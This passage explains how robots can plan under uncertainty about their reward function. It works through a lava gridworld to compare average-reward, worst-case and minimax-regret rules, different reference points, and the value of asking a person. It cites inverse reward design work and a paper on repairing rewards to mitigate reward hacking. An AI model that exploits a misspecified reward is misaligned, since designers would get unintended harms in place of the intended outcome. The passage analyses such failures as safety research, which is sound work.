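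Without the assumption about waste, a robot might gain a little of a rewarded attribute by destroying a vast amount of an omitted one, and the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately. The remedies that use changing proxies also assume that the person can judge the sensitivity of attributes they left out. That is more plausible for community well-being, which designers know about but cannot easily measure, than for a harm nobody has thought of.

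### Planning with several possible rewards

A robot can be cautious by planning with all the rewards that are still plausible, rather than just the most probable one. Suppose each step has a reward of −1. A shortcut takes three steps, one of them on lava, and the long way takes six. The training map contained no lava, so the IRD posterior still gives equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10.

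| Weight on lava | Short cut | Long way | Gain from the short cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −13 | −6 | −7 |
| 0 | −3 | −6 | +3 |
| +10 | +7 | −6 | +13 |
| Average | −3 | −6 | +3 |

A robot that maximises average reward crosses the lava because its expected gain is 3. It would do the same if the extreme weights were −1,000 and +1,000, since only their average matters. A robot that maximises worst-case reward goes the long way, because the worst case is −6 on that route and −13 across the lava.

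The worst-case rule also ignores how probable each weight is. If the weight had a 98 per cent chance of being +10 and a 1 per cent chance of being each of the other two values, the short cut would gain 12.7 on average, but the robot would still refuse it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot also avoids unfamiliar things that might be good, "like a giant pot of gold".

In an appendix, they compare two versions of the rule. Both draw a sample of weight vectors w from the posterior. The version for whole trajectories finds the worst weight vector for each route:

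ξ\* = argmax over ξ of [min over w of w·φ(ξ)]

The version for single steps can find a different worst weight vector at every state s_t:

ξ\* = argmax over ξ of Σₜ [min over w of w·φ(s_t)]

Suppose the sample contains two weight vectors, one with −10 for lava and +10 for mud, and the other with these values reversed. If a route crosses one cell of each, their values sum to 0 under either vector, so the whole-trajectory rule scores the two cells as 0, while the per-step rule scores them as −20.

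The per-step rule was substantially more robust than the whole-trajectory rule in the Lavaland tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because they had only a sample of the posterior. Suppose four unfamiliar terrains each have an independent one-in-three chance of being bad. In a sample of 20 weight vectors, each terrain will almost certainly be bad in at least one vector. But the chance that at least one of the 20 vectors makes all four bad is only 22 per cent, so the whole-trajectory rule often misses the true worst case.

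### The reference point

Both rules depend on what counts as zero reward. Adding the same amount to every route's score under one candidate reward does not change which route ranks highest under that candidate, but it can change which candidate gives a route its lowest score. In the lava example, if every reward is measured relative to the short cut, the short cut scores 0 under all three lava weights, while the long way scores +7, −3 or −13. The long way's lowest score is now −13, so the worst-case rule chooses the short cut and sends the robot across the lava.

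Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

- With the initial state at zero, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain.
- With the average feature counts from training at zero, it tends to repeat what it would have done in the training environment.
- The third option compares each trajectory with all the others available, by subtracting log Z(w) from its reward.

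The training feature counts worked best. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, where the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation. They chose the planner for their main experiment using these comparisons, which they ran on the same side-effect and sensor-conflict tasks, so the main results for those two tasks may somewhat overstate the method's performance.

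This reference point can fail because caution relative to the training behaviour preserves any harm already in that behaviour. If the courier robot's training map included the courtyard, the robot crossed it under the stated reward, so crossing is the reference. Suppose the true penalty for crossing could be anything from 0 to 10 minutes. Going round then gains between −2 and +8 minutes relative to crossing, so under the worst-case rule the robot crosses. If the reference is instead the human courier's usual detour, crossing gains between −8 and +2 minutes, and the robot takes the detour.

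### Asking, imitating and limiting the loss

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, judge the worst case of a choice by its loss instead of its reward. They consider every reward function that the evidence allows, without assigning probabilities, and choose the option whose greatest possible loss is smallest. For planning, the loss under a given reward function is the return of the best policy for that function minus the return of the chosen policy.

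In the lava example, the robust choice is, surprisingly, to drive into the lava on 65 per cent of runs. The long way loses 13 if the lava weight is +10, and the short cut loses 7 if it is −10. If the robot crosses with probability p, its greatest possible loss is the larger of 7p and 13(1 − p). This is smallest when p is 0.65, where it equals 4.55.

| Rule | Behaviour | Gain if lava is −10 | If 0 | If +10 |
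|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | Crosses | −7 | +3 | +13 |
| Highest worst-case reward, no adjustment for a reference point | Long way | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay near demonstrations that avoid lava | Long way | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest worst-case loss | Crosses on 65% of runs | −4.6 | +2.0 | +8.5 |
| Ask first, at a cost of 1 | Crosses unless lava is −10 | −1 | +2 | +12 |

The gains in the table are relative to taking the long way without asking. Those for the robot that crosses on 65 per cent of runs are averages. If the worst possible lava weight were −1,000, that robot would cross on only about 1.3 per cent of runs. This rule treats a missed benefit as seriously as an equal harm, so the analyst should not include a weight of +10 without some reason to think lava could be valuable.

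Lazzati and Metelli call the loss that remains under the best choice the "uninformativeness" of the evidence. If this loss is too large, the analyst needs more evidence or has to accept a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles a narrower task than planning. It estimates how much better one policy is than another under a person's unknown reward by finding the smallest and largest differences consistent with the evidence and returning the midpoint.

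In a simulated road with three kinds of object, the evidence was consistent with differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returned 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82. The true difference was 0.39, so the actual error was 0.19. Picking an arbitrary reward that fitted the evidence could have led to an error of 1.64. The researchers gave the algorithm the exact policies and transition probabilities, which an analyst would normally have to estimate.

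Lazzati and Metelli point out that some imitation methods also amount to this kind of robust choice. These methods minimise the largest amount by which the robot could fall short of the demonstrator under any reward in a given set. If those rewards are linear in the features, a robot that matches the demonstrator's feature counts does as well as the demonstrator under all of them. This guarantee covers only the recorded features. For example, the robot that crossed the courtyard as often as the courier, but on randomly chosen days, matched the log and still met the children.

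Staying near existing behaviour also limits how much the robot can improve. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* includes a baseline that pursues the stated reward while staying close to a reference policy. The repair method did better with the same reference policies. They were too poor for the robot to perform well by staying close to them, but even a random reference policy was useful for comparisons.

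Asking a person can remove the uncertainty. If the robot learns the lava weight before it chooses a route, its average gain is 5.3 steps, minus the steps it gives up to ask. The robot that maximises average reward gains 3 without asking, so the answer is worth up to 2.3 steps to it. The answer is worth up to 4.55 steps to a robot that minimises its worst-case loss. It is worth nothing to a robot that considers only worst-case reward, with the long way as its reference, because the answer may be −10, and the robot would then have given up steps to ask and still take the long way.

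Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that a key use of the posterior will be asking the designer follow-up questions. The calculations behind these questions assume that the person asked knows the answer. If the robot asks the courier about the passage, the courier will say that it is fine, and the robot will keep waking the nurse, more confident than before that the passage is acceptable.
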